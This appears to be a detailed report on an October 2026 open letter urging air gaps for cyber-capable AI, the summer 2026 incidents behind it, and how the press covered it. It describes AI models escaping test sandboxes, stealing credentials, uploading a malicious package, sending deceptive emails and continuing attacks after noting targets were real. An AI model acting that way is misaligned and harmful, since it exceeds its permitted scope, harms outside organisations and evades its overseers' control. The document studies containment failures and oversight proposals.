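# How governments and the press received the October 2026 call to air-gap cyber-capable AI

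## Containment, air gaps and the security incidents of summer 2026

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. They asked for strong containment of such models, by means including disconnection from the internet, and for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of incidents. Over the preceding summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that some of their models had broken into outside organisations' computers during security tests.

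### Basic terms

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems with little or no human help. Attackers and defenders use the same skill, because a company has to find a weakness in its systems before it can fix it.

Developers measure a model's hacking ability before they release it. In a common exercise called "capture the flag", testers build a simulated network for a fictional company, hide a piece of text (the flag) on one of its machines, and instruct the model to break in and retrieve it. They often switch off the filters that block hacking requests in the public product to find out the most the model can do. The model then attacks at close to full strength, and the test environment has to keep the attack from reaching real targets.

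Those surroundings are normally a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. An air gap means that a computer system has no network connection to the outside, including the internet, and many sandboxes don't have one.

Suppose a tester wants a model to attack a simulated bank and expects it to need some common software tools. She can put the sandbox on an ordinary server and add a gatekeeper program that passes only requests for tools on an approved list. The model cannot open a web page or send an email, but its machine is still connected to the internet through the gatekeeper, so the protection depends on the gatekeeper's rules and code. Alternatively, she can copy the tools onto a drive and carry it to a room where the machines have no cable or wireless link to anything outside. A wrong setting in that room may let the model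 wreck the simulated bank and the machines around it, but it does not give the model a network route to a stranger's computer. This setup is less convenient and less realistic, because the tester has to walk back for any tool she forgot and the model never works with the live internet that a human attacker would use.

Companies do not always distinguish air gaps from filtered connections, so a system they call "isolated" may not be air-gapped. OpenAI (2026) described the environment that its models left in July as "highly isolated", although machines in it had a filtered connection and could fetch software packages through an intermediary server inside the company.

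Containment is broader than either term. It covers all the technical and procedural measures that keep a model inside the environment its operators set for it, including network rules, live monitoring, control over passwords, clear instructions about which systems the model may attack, and giving someone the authority to stop the run. A containment failure occurs when a model reaches systems outside that environment.

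### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In the best-known case, an intruder broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that programs use to identify themselves. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site. It could tell from a log of more than 17,000 events that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but it did not yet know which model. It referred the matter to law enforcement.

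On 21 July OpenAI said that the intruder was two of its own models, the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. They had been taking a hacking test inside OpenAI with reduced safeguards, and they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also mentions a separate case that OpenAI had disclosed a day earlier, in which a pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI had paused that model.

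OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave the fullest account of the damage. The models had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data, gained credentials to the company's messaging platform and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They had also taken control of part of an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. In late July OpenAI had already reported that the models had accessed four accounts on four other services. Within OpenAI, they had gained administrator rights over a research cluster, but the company found no effect on its customers' data.

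How long detection took depends on which event is counted as the start. The models began using Hugging Face credentials on about 10 July, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within a week. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, about nine days after the credentials were first used, and staff made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July. But OpenAI dates its models' first unauthorised internet access to 26 May, during training. One internal team saw some of this access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how much it mattered, and the tests resumed. Counted from May, nearly eight weeks passed before the alert that led to the full investigation. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a newsletter issue for general readers, put the delay at several days. That is fair for the Hugging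 Face breach but leaves out the earlier access.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day as the company's August report.

### Anthropic's review and the British tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes them. In one, the model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious impact. In another, the model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran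 on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials the model then took and used. In the third, a research model broke into a company's internet-facing application.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

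All three incidents involved a test environment at Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in the model's own aims and conduct.

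That description fits the open connection better than it fits what happened next. The model attacked the first organisation in four separate runs. In each run, it wrote at some point in its reasoning that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. The research model, the newest of the three, did stop when it reached the same conclusion, though only after it had broken in. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of progress but warns against reading much into three incidents that were not designed as an experiment.

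On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines advanced models for the UK government, disclosed that AI agents had also acted against real people and organisations during one of its tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included creating fake identities on GitHub and sending deceptive emails. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knew of no real-world harm.

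AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute deliberately tests models with access to the open internet, to see what they could do in the hands of an attacker, so the access was not a configuration error. Instructions set the limits on what the agents could do. According to OpenAI (2026), which published its own account on the same day, the institute told the agents which simulated networks they could attack but did not spell out how they could use the internet. The test began on 25 July. Monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, a much faster detection than in the other cases, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

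### The same tester at OpenAI, Meta and Google

On 4 August, OpenAI reported a second outside incident, which had also happened at Irregular. A model had broken into a real website whose name matched that of the fictional target, and had found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular informed OpenAI on 29 July and found no effect beyond the site's own data. OpenAI gave no date for the break-in, so the delay in detection is unknown.

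Meta disclosed an incident of its own on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes the company's admission that a model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service after a wrong setting at Irregular gave it internet access. Meta did not name the victim. The technology news site The Information, cited by Reuters, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the victim's internal systems. Reuters had no date for the break-in or its discovery. On 7 August the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about the company's sandboxing, anomaly detection and rules for testing models with weaker safeguards.

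Google's case became public last. On 18 September the company confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that its Gemini model had broken into the systems of three companies in May, again in a test at Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the model stopped once it had identified the companies as real. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), it took no information from them. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the developers concerned in late July. By that account, Google received notice roughly two to three months after the break-ins and confirmed them publicly about seven weeks later.

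There were fewer separate breakdowns than the disclosures from four companies suggest. Anthropic's three incidents, Google's three, Meta's one and one of OpenAI's all trace back to the same tester, Irregular, which told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. There may also have been fewer victims than the disclosures suggest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a case in which a fictional target shared its name with a real company. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name theirs, so an outsider cannot tell whether several developers' models broke into the same company.

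The open connection at Irregular may not have been a plain accident. Irregular, Anthropic and OpenAI all described it as one, but an unnamed source told Axios that the sandbox had internet access so that testers could get a realistic picture, and that the companies had not fully agreed on how such tests should run. Anthropic's own account partly supports this, since it mentions a misunderstanding with its partner as well as a wrong setting. The cause matters for prevention, because a technical check can catch a wrong setting, while a misunderstanding about whether the connection should exist calls for a written agreement between developer and tester.

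No machine in these cases had an air gap. OpenAI's own test environment had a filtered connection, Irregular's had an open one that the developers did not expect, and the British institute had opened its connection deliberately. The incidents are therefore useful evidence about weak barriers, but they did not test a full disconnection. None of the organisations involved announced a general move to air gaps afterwards. OpenAI promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. The British institute began building controls over when agents can go online, and monitoring that could block them in real time. Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the risk of internet access against the realism it adds to tests.

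### "Pacing the Frontier" and the call for independent watchdogs

Neither of the two public appeals issued in the same months was about cutting models off from the internet. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, staff of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about the automation of AI research, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors. The signatories saw a real risk that capabilities would then grow faster than people could understand or control.

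The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown across the industry would need. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They argued that a company or country that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so everybody has to slow down together, and that this works only if each can verify what the others are doing. The tools for this do not yet exist, they said, and should be built before they become necessary.

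The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. Reported totals rose over time because the list stayed open. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives 1,134 signatories on the day of publication. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day with the same total, made up of 867 named people and 267 anonymous ones. A day later, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200, and by 2 August Willison had 1,324. Outsiders cannot check the anonymous signatures, which made up nearly a quarter of the first day's total.

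In August companies published their own letter on cyber defence. By mid-September the debate had shifted to whether AI threatened humanity's survival. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) describes the following week, in which the heads of several AI companies called for action and President Donald Trump opposed it. Six US technology companies also signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments, in September.

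Several company heads had by then said they favoured letting outside evaluators work inside their firms. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of organisations that test AI systems, responded with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It demanded that all frontier AI companies, those building the most advanced models, take in such evaluators. The evaluators would examine the models, any significant incidents of real-world harm, and how the company trains, deploys and safeguards its systems. They would keep full editorial control over their findings. No AI company could own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they found. The signatories also wanted several evaluating organisations at each company, so that differences of opinion would come to light.

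The Forum gives the number of signatories only as "100+", which is less precise than the count for the July statement. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, also reported more than 100 experts, including Hinton, who would sign the letter on containment less than a month later. Another signatory, David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, used to lead a team at Anthropic that evaluated the alignment of its models. He told Vennavally-Rao that companies should not be "grading their own homework", and he claimed that OpenAI had not disclosed every case in which it had lost control of a model. If he is right, the list of containment failures from that summer is incomplete.

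The summer's incidents give some support to the demand for outside scrutiny, since Anthropic found its three incidents only when it went looking, months after they happened. But Irregular and the British institute were outside testers, and both had containment failures of their own. An independent evaluator may be more willing to report a breach than the company whose model caused it, but the evaluator's machines need containment just as much.

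Some critics also doubted that the Forum's members were independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined its twelve member organisations in late November. It found that the same people had moved between several of them and the AI companies, and that many of the organisations received money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. The Forum's minimum conditions rule out ownership by an AI company and payment for a favourable result. Shared donors and former jobs at OpenAI would fall only under its general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.

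## What the letter of 13 October asked for and who signed it

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) is under 400 words long, excluding signatures. The signatories ask everyone who works with cyber-capable models to contain them immediately, starting with an air gap. They also want an international body to standardise safer ways of connecting these models to the internet and to keep a record of containment failures. Organisations would have to report their failures to that body, and the reports would eventually become public.

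The scientists who signed the letter accept two explanations of the summer's incidents and ask for work on both problems. The first is that the models behaved unpredictably, which makes the incidents a problem of alignment. The second is that companies neglected ordinary security and could have prevented the break-ins with better sandboxes. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) had likewise attributed the incidents in August to avoidable mistakes by the people who built the test environments. The signatories also predict that, without immediate changes, such incidents will continue and do far more damage to critical infrastructure, but they offer no evidence for this beyond the incidents themselves.

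### Drafting and signatures

The two explanations correspond roughly to two research communities, AI and security. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto who helped draft the letter, told Nichols (2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*) that he and his colleagues were concerned about models "breaking containment during testing" and wrote the letter after talking with people in both fields. Nichols names no other drafter.

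The letter's own site lists 420 signatories. Press counts are slightly lower. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) gives about 400 people from 34 countries, and *«Хрещені батьки ШІ» і 406 науковців закликали негайно відключити штучний інтелект*, from the Ukrainian news site ВолиньPost, gives 406, also from 34 countries. The organisers probably added names after journalists received the text. According to Nichols, nearly 70 signatories are Canadian, or about one in six.

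Most of the signatories work at universities or public research institutes, whereas those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July worked at AI companies. The security researchers include the cryptographer Dan Boneh of Stanford, David Basin of ETH Zurich, Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon and Ron Deibert of the Citizen Lab in Toronto, which investigates digital surveillance. The AI researchers include Yejin Choi of Stanford, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State and Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia. Haixin Duan of Tsinghua University in Beijing also signed. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn* (2026) picks out Nicolas Papernot, Catherine Régis and Gillian Hadfield, signatories who have roles in Canadian government bodies.

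Headlines focused on Hinton and Bengio, but both had signed many earlier open letters about the dangers of AI, so their signatures are weak evidence of how worrying these particular incidents were. The security researchers' signatures are better evidence, because their field is building and breaking barriers between computer systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

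### Isolation now

The recommendation on containment is the only one an organisation could have followed the next day. It covers everyone "developing, deploying, and testing" cyber-capable models, including the AI companies, outside testers such as Irregular, and the British government's AI Security Institute.

The letter asks all of them to adopt "high-assurance" containment, a term security engineers use for systems whose builders can show strong evidence that they work as intended. It also asks them to "initially default to airgapping". The paragraphs before the recommendations mention an air gap only as one example of strong sandboxing, but the recommendation makes it the starting point. *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) accurately describes this as models being "cut off from the internet by default". A default allows exceptions. An organisation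 that wanted a connection would presumably need a good reason, but the signatories do not say who would judge it.

According to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), technology firms had for a generation isolated the sandboxes in which they examine malware and mobile apps. In August, after the break-ins, security specialists were debating whether to connect their sandboxes to the internet so that tests would show what a model can do in the real world. The letter would keep the sandboxes isolated. Without an exception, it would also rule out tests like the British institute's in July, for which the institute deliberately opened an internet connection.

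The signatories accept that some models will stay online, and propose that the actions a containment system permits these models should depend on how well people can predict their behaviour. A company might let a model read web pages but stop it from logging in to websites or running code it has downloaded. The company could then lift those limits as it learns more about the model's behaviour. The letter does not give a method for measuring predictability. Its signatories call the balance a "significant challenge" and want AI and security researchers to work on it together.

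The scientists also asked for more research on AI safety and more emphasis on containment technologies and procedures, though they did not name a funder or a sum. If the research succeeded, people could predict models' behavior better and build more precise barriers, so fewer models would need full isolation.

### Which models, and for how long

The letter does not define "cyber-capable", and how disruptive its recommendation would be depends on the definition. If the term means any model that can find and exploit weaknesses with little help, it covers products already on the market. When OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, it had already released GPT-5.6 Sol. A higher threshold might cover only unreleased research models.

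In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a letter on cyber defence that used the same term for something they wanted to spread. One of its principles, listed in Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*, was to "Empower more defenders with cyber-capable AI." The letter's text on OpenAI's site, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, says that AI-enabled attacks will soon become more common and that defenders have limited time to repair weaknesses that have built up over years. A hospital cannot use a model over the internet if the developer keeps that model behind an air gap. The August and October letters are therefore compatible only if the isolation does not cover released products, or if defenders run the model inside their own closed networks.

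It is unclear whether the letter asks companies to stop offering cyber-capable models to the public. Its recommendation covers "deploying", which, taken literally, would require a company to withdraw such a model from public sale, since customers reach it through the internet. The signatories probably did not mean to go that far. They refer to "all internet-connected AI models" as things that will continue to exist, and Lie's stated worry was about testing. A company could let a model answer customers online but run code only on a machine with no outside connection. That would fit the letter's apparent intent, although it is not strictly an air gap.

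"Deploying" could also refer to a developer's use of its own models for internal work, such as programming. The Center for AI Safety noted in its newsletter that the summer's escapes had increased concern about such use. The letter has no provision for models with published weights. Anyone can download and run these models, so their developer can no longer disconnect the copies.

The letter also gives no end date for the isolation, only the words "initially" and "in the short term". Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, wrote that models should stay offline "until they're proven safe", and the headline of dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026) includes the same condition. The signatories set no such condition, and proving a model safe would be much harder for a developer than meeting a published standard. The signatories more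 plausibly expect the air gap to end once the international body has standards for connected models.

The Center for AI Safety expected that it would take years to make computer security strong enough for robust containment, and that AI capabilities would advance much faster. If the center is right, and if no exceptions apply, a measure meant for the "short term" could outlast several generations of models.

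### An international body and compulsory reports

The body's main task would be to standardise approaches to alignment and containment that, "unlike airgapping", let a model reach beyond its sandbox. Two months earlier, an Anthropic spokesperson quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had made a similar request for "stronger, shared standards" for building and securing test environments, but did not mention an international body. Such standards might have prevented the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over internet access.

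The body would also "record and track containment failures". Reuters calls this record a registry of significant incidents, but the letter does not use the word "registry" or limit the record to significant incidents.

The signatories mention governments only once, as parties to consult alongside AI and cybersecurity experts. They do not say who should found the body they propose, which countries should join, who should pay or when it should begin. They want it to be "mandated" to keep its record, and in practice a mandate covering companies in several countries would have to come from governments. According to Reuters, developers and testers should act immediately while governments work towards a more formal regime. That order makes sense, but no recommendation addresses governments directly, so they would have to infer their part in it.

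It is also unclear whether the body could enforce anything. Best practices are binding only if a law, contract or regulator requires them, and the signatories do not ask for powers to inspect a laboratory, stop a test or fine a company. Reporting is the only thing that organisations "must" do under the recommendations, but there is no penalty for failing to report, and a duty to do so would need national laws or an agreement that companies had signed.

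Reuters also attributes to the researchers the views that advanced models need independent oversight and that voluntary commitments by industry are not enough, but neither position is in the letter. Some signatories do favour outside scrutiny. Hinton had also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter, which contained detailed demands for it. The October letter, which has 420 signatories, does not include those demands. The body it proposes would have no inspectors of its own and would learn of incidents through reports.

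The signatories also do not specify whether the reporting duty falls on the developer, the tester or the victim, or how quickly they must report. The duty applies to "security incidents involving containment failure", while the body's record covers containment failures in general, so a model that leaves its sandbox and harms nobody might belong in the record without anyone having to report it. OpenAI's pre-release model that posted to GitHub in July could be such a case. The signatories want the reports to serve both learning and accountability, but these can conflict, because staff may describe their mistakes less frankly if their account could be used as evidence against their employer.

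The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, already runs a public monitor of AI incidents that draws on published articles. Its entry on the summer's escapes, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), is dated 10 August. The summary, labelled "AI generated", names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. It doesn't include Google because the press did not report Google's case until September. A compulsory reporting system could have recorded the case earlier if Google or Irregular had noticed and reported it.

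### The Hugging Face breach under the letter's proposals

The signatories do not name any company. The Austrian press agency APA linked their warning to a repeat of the attack on Hugging Face (*Forscher fordern strengere Regulierung von KI-Modellen*, News.at, 2026). That breach is a good example for working through their proposals.

According to OODA Loop's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym on machines that could fetch software packages through an intermediary server. The law firm Allens (2026) points out that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards because the test took place in a sandbox. The models were therefore less restrained once they got out. With an air gap, staff would have copied the packages onto the test machines in advance and cut every link to the outside. The models might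 still have taken over machines inside the isolated network, much as they gained administrator rights over a research cluster at OpenAI, but they would have had no network route to Hugging Face.

The isolation would have had to begin well before the test. OpenAI dates the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May, during training, a stage covered by the letter's word "developing". OpenAI would have had to keep the research model offline throughout. What it would have had to do with GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the meaning of "deploying". It would have had either to disconnect only the copies it was training and testing, or to keep the product off the market.

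None of this would have followed automatically. OpenAI considered its test environment "highly isolated", and it might have argued that the filtered connection already met the recommendation or deserved an exception. Under the letter, nobody would have been responsible for checking that claim before the test began.

OpenAI would then have owed the international body a report. The due date depends on what counts as an incident and who has to know about it. The access on 26 May was a containment failure, and one internal team saw some of it in late May. A report then would have arrived about six weeks before the models began using Hugging Face credentials, perhaps early enough for someone to ask why the tests were continuing. If the duty had begun only when staff connected the activity with Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 20 July, after the damage was done.

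A reporting rule cannot help until someone notices the incident. The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models initially went unnoticed, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). The letter asks for containment "procedures" but does not mention monitoring, which its third recommendation depends on.

A shared record might have helped most in mid-July, when Hugging Face did not yet know whose AI system had broken in and OpenAI had not grasped the importance of its related incident on 5 July. If both companies had reported to the same office, its staff could have compared the two accounts and might have identified the source before 20 July. Victims as well as developers would have had to report, which the letter does not clearly ask for. Hugging Face instead went to law enforcement. In early August, according to The Philadelphia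 Inquirer, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records.

A registry would not necessarily have informed the public sooner. OpenAI admitted its part a day after making the connection, which is faster than a promise to tell the public "eventually" would require. But a registry might have produced a fuller account earlier. On 18 August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) was still relaying new information about how OpenAI's agents had communicated and collaborated before the attack. Landymore puts the number of agents at 1,000 and says they talked to each other on online message boards.

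The letter sets no time limit for publication. A firm date would have made more difference for Google's break-ins, which Google confirmed about seven weeks after Irregular's notice in late July. With a 30-day limit, the public would have known by the end of August.

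## How news agencies and English-language outlets reported the letter

Most English-language articles about the letter reprint or rewrite a news agency report, so a few agency writers shaped what most readers learned. Reuters led with the proposed international body, and the Canadian Press led with the warning of worse hacking to come. A report distributed by dpa-AFX, a German financial news agency, led with the call to cut models off from the internet.

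The letter probably became public at 6 a.m. in Ottawa on 13 October. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) is time-stamped 4 a.m. on paNOW, a local news site in Saskatchewan, and the Winnipeg Free Press posted the same report under Karadeglija's byline at 5 a.m. Both times correspond to 6 a.m. in Ottawa. The exact hour suggests that the organisers had sent journalists the text in advance and asked them to wait. The Austrian agency APA had a German report on News.at within the hour, and by 7:41 a.m. Ottawa time a Pakistani newspaper had rewritten the Reuters report.

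### What the agencies included and left out

The Bangladeshi site bdnews24 published the Reuters report under the headline *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*. The report opens with the call for a body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting. The second paragraph covers the registry and its eventual publication, and the isolation of models comes third. The report leaves out the request for more research on AI safety and the fact that incident reporting would be compulsory.

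The Canadian Press includes the research, containment technologies and a body to standardise best practices. It omits the record of containment failures and the scientists' call to require companies to report them.

The Canadian report also makes the air gap sound more optional than the letter does. It quotes the sentence that gives disconnection as only one example of strong sandboxing, but not the recommendation that makes it the default. Reuters comes closer when it paraphrases the letter as saying that models should "initially be isolated from external networks", although that sentence refers to advanced AI models in general.

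Neither agency explains how the air gap relates to the international body. In the letter, the models start out air-gapped, and the body's standards apply to those that people later want to connect. Reuters describes these standards only as "industry-wide containment standards", so the two proposals look separate. A reader could easily conclude that the scientists want to keep these models offline indefinitely and also want a regulator for them.

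The agencies gave very different accounts of the summer's incidents. The Canadian Press names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google and briefly describes what each company's models did. Its statement that Meta's model "accessed the internet on its own" is misleading, because Meta had said that a wrong setting at its outside tester gave the model access. Reuters names no company in connection with the break-ins. It mentions Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta only as signatories of the White House accord, so a reader new to the story would see them as companies that had promised to be careful.

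### Voices and government context

The Canadian Press quotes the letter directly three times, while Reuters paraphrases it throughout. Neither report quotes an interview with a signatory or includes a government's or company's reaction to the letter.

The officials in the Reuters report had spoken or acted before the letter came out, and Reuters gives the day in each case. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had told the agency the previous Friday that EU law was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. On Sunday the Trump administration had lifted a block on Britain's AI Security Institute getting early access to American models.

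Reuters ends its report by noting that Yann LeCun did not sign and that he regards the recent incidents more as engineering failures than as signs of an existential risk. Placed there, his position reads like the opposing view, which overstates the disagreement about the cause of the break-ins. The signatories accept poor security practice as one of two explanations for the incidents, and they do not mention existential risk.

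The Canadian Press added Canadian context. It reported that two signatories, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, co-lead the research program at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and that a third, Gillian Hadfield, had recently joined Prime Minister Mark Carney's AI advisory council. It ended with another position that predated the letter. The artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, had talked to other G7 governments in September about a "technology stability board".

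These choices gave readers different impressions of where governments stood. In the Reuters report, the scientists want something new, while the EU considers its existing law adequate and the US government relies on voluntary promises. The Canadian report shows that people close to the government have signed the letter and that a minister is already discussing an international body. Both reports are factually accurate, and each agency picked the officials who would most interest its own customers.

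### The dpa-AFX report

The third report, *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, was online in English on the German financial portal FinanzNachrichten by 15 October. Its opening line lists Washington and the news agency dpa-AFX but no reporter, so we know that dpa-AFX distributed the report but not whether the agency's own staff wrote it.

The report gives the air gap the prominence that Reuters gave the international body. Its headline applies the demand to "AI models" in general, and the first sentence narrows it to advanced cyber-capable ones. That sentence also calls the more than 400 scientists pioneers of artificial intelligence. Reuters more accurately uses "pioneers" only for Hinton and Bengio, since many signatories work in computer security and did not build the field of AI.

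### Reprints, rewrites and one interview

Outlets that reprinted an agency's text unchanged still added material around it. The summary under bdnews24's headline mentions "plans to make the registry public", although nobody had agreed to set up a registry. BNN Bloomberg ran The Canadian Press report in its business section with a video interview, whose caption begins with warnings that AI "will kill us all or take over the internet within months". Neither prediction is in the letter. The page's short title, shown in browser tabs, also omits the words "unless changes are made", which turns a conditional warning into a forecast.

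Rewriting introduced more serious errors. In Pakistan, The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) follows the Reuters text closely without naming the agency. It puts a sentence by Reuters about the registry in quotation marks, so a reader would naturally take it for the scientists' words. It also drops "initially" from the demand for isolation, which makes a temporary measure sound permanent.

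The same article presents Reuters' background as part of the letter. Reuters attributed to the researchers the view that voluntary commitments were not enough, then mentioned the White House accord in a separate paragraph. The News International reports that the letter itself "referred to" the commitments by technology executives. The letter mentions neither the accord nor voluntary commitments. Reuters may have got the point about voluntary commitments from a signatory, since the letter's website lists contacts for journalists, but its report attributes the point to the letter. The News International also drops the date of Virkkunen's remark, so it looks like Brussels' reply to the scientists.

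The American technology site Futurism published Landymore's article a day later, on 14 October. He credits Reuters for the main facts and quotes the letter "as quoted by BNN Bloomberg". He therefore got the quotation through The Canadian Press and its customer BNN Bloomberg, although the letter itself is public. The quotation is accurate, but the phrase "until they're proven safe" in the article's previous sentence is not.

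BetaKit, a Canadian site that covers start-ups, provided the clearest example of independent reporting. It spoke by phone to David Lie, who helped draft the letter, and linked to the letter. Its short article explains the duty to report, and the reasons for it, better than either agency does, but does not mention air gaps. The Canadian Press reported the call for disconnection but not the reporting duty.

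### Headlines against the letter's wording

Many people see only a headline and perhaps the line below it. The table compares the most telling phrases from those headlines and lines with the nearest wording in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*.

| Source | Phrase in the headline or summary | Nearest wording in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, on bdnews24 | "enforce safety standards" | "standardizes, for the public good, best practices" |
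| BetaKit | "international AI regulator" | "an international body" |
| The News International | "global AI oversight body" | "an international body" |
| Landymore, Futurism | "so out of control" | "our currently limited ability to predict" |
| dpa-AFX | "until they are proven safe" | "in the short term"; "initially" |
| Kervin, Digital Journal | "cut off from the internet by default" | "initially default to airgapping" |

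The word "enforce" in the headline is wrong, because the signatories don't ask for the power to enforce anything. An editor at bdnews24 probably added it, since the URL of Reuters' own page, which Landymore links to, contains "oversee", as does the first sentence of the report. Reuters mentions enforcement only when noting that the White House accord has no formal mechanism for it. The headline also replaces "containment standards" with the broader "safety standards", which could cover anything from biased answers to chemical weapons.

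BetaKit's "regulator" has a similar fault. A regulator can normally investigate and punish companies, whereas the body in the letter would write down best practices and keep a record. The word better fits Solomon's proposed board, which BetaKit says would regulate testing and the release of models, and which it suggests might be the solution the scientists want. The News International's "oversight body" is vaguer and therefore closer to what the letter describes, although the letter does not use "oversight" either.

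The phrase "out of control" in Futurism's headline exaggerates a concern that the signatories do have. They write that people have limited ability to predict what models will do, and they mention misaligned goals as a possible cause of a security failure. But they give equal weight to the possibility that companies were careless, which the headline leaves out. The headline also says that models in general need air-gapping "for the Safety of Us All", while the letter's warning concerns critical infrastructure.

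The origin of "proven safe" is harder to trace. Landymore credits the Reuters report and the Canadian one, but neither contains the phrase. He could have taken it from the dpa-AFX report, or dpa-AFX could have taken it from him, but the two writers could also have arrived at it separately. The signatories say "initially" without saying what should end the isolation, and proof of safety is an obvious guess for a writer filling that gap.

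Digital Journal's summary is the most faithful of the six. Kervin keeps both the default and the restriction to "hacking-capable" models, in plain words, and omits only "initially". Brevity does not excuse the other headlines, because the accurate "by default" is shorter than "until they are proven safe".

### Four days of coverage

English-language coverage lasted from Tuesday to Friday. Most outlets published on 13 October, Futurism followed on the 14th, and the dpa-AFX report was online by the 15th. The last article that turns up in general news searches is Digital Journal's, posted at 5:44 p.m. Ottawa time on 16 October.

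No article from this period reports that a government or company answered the letter, so journalists had little to follow up.

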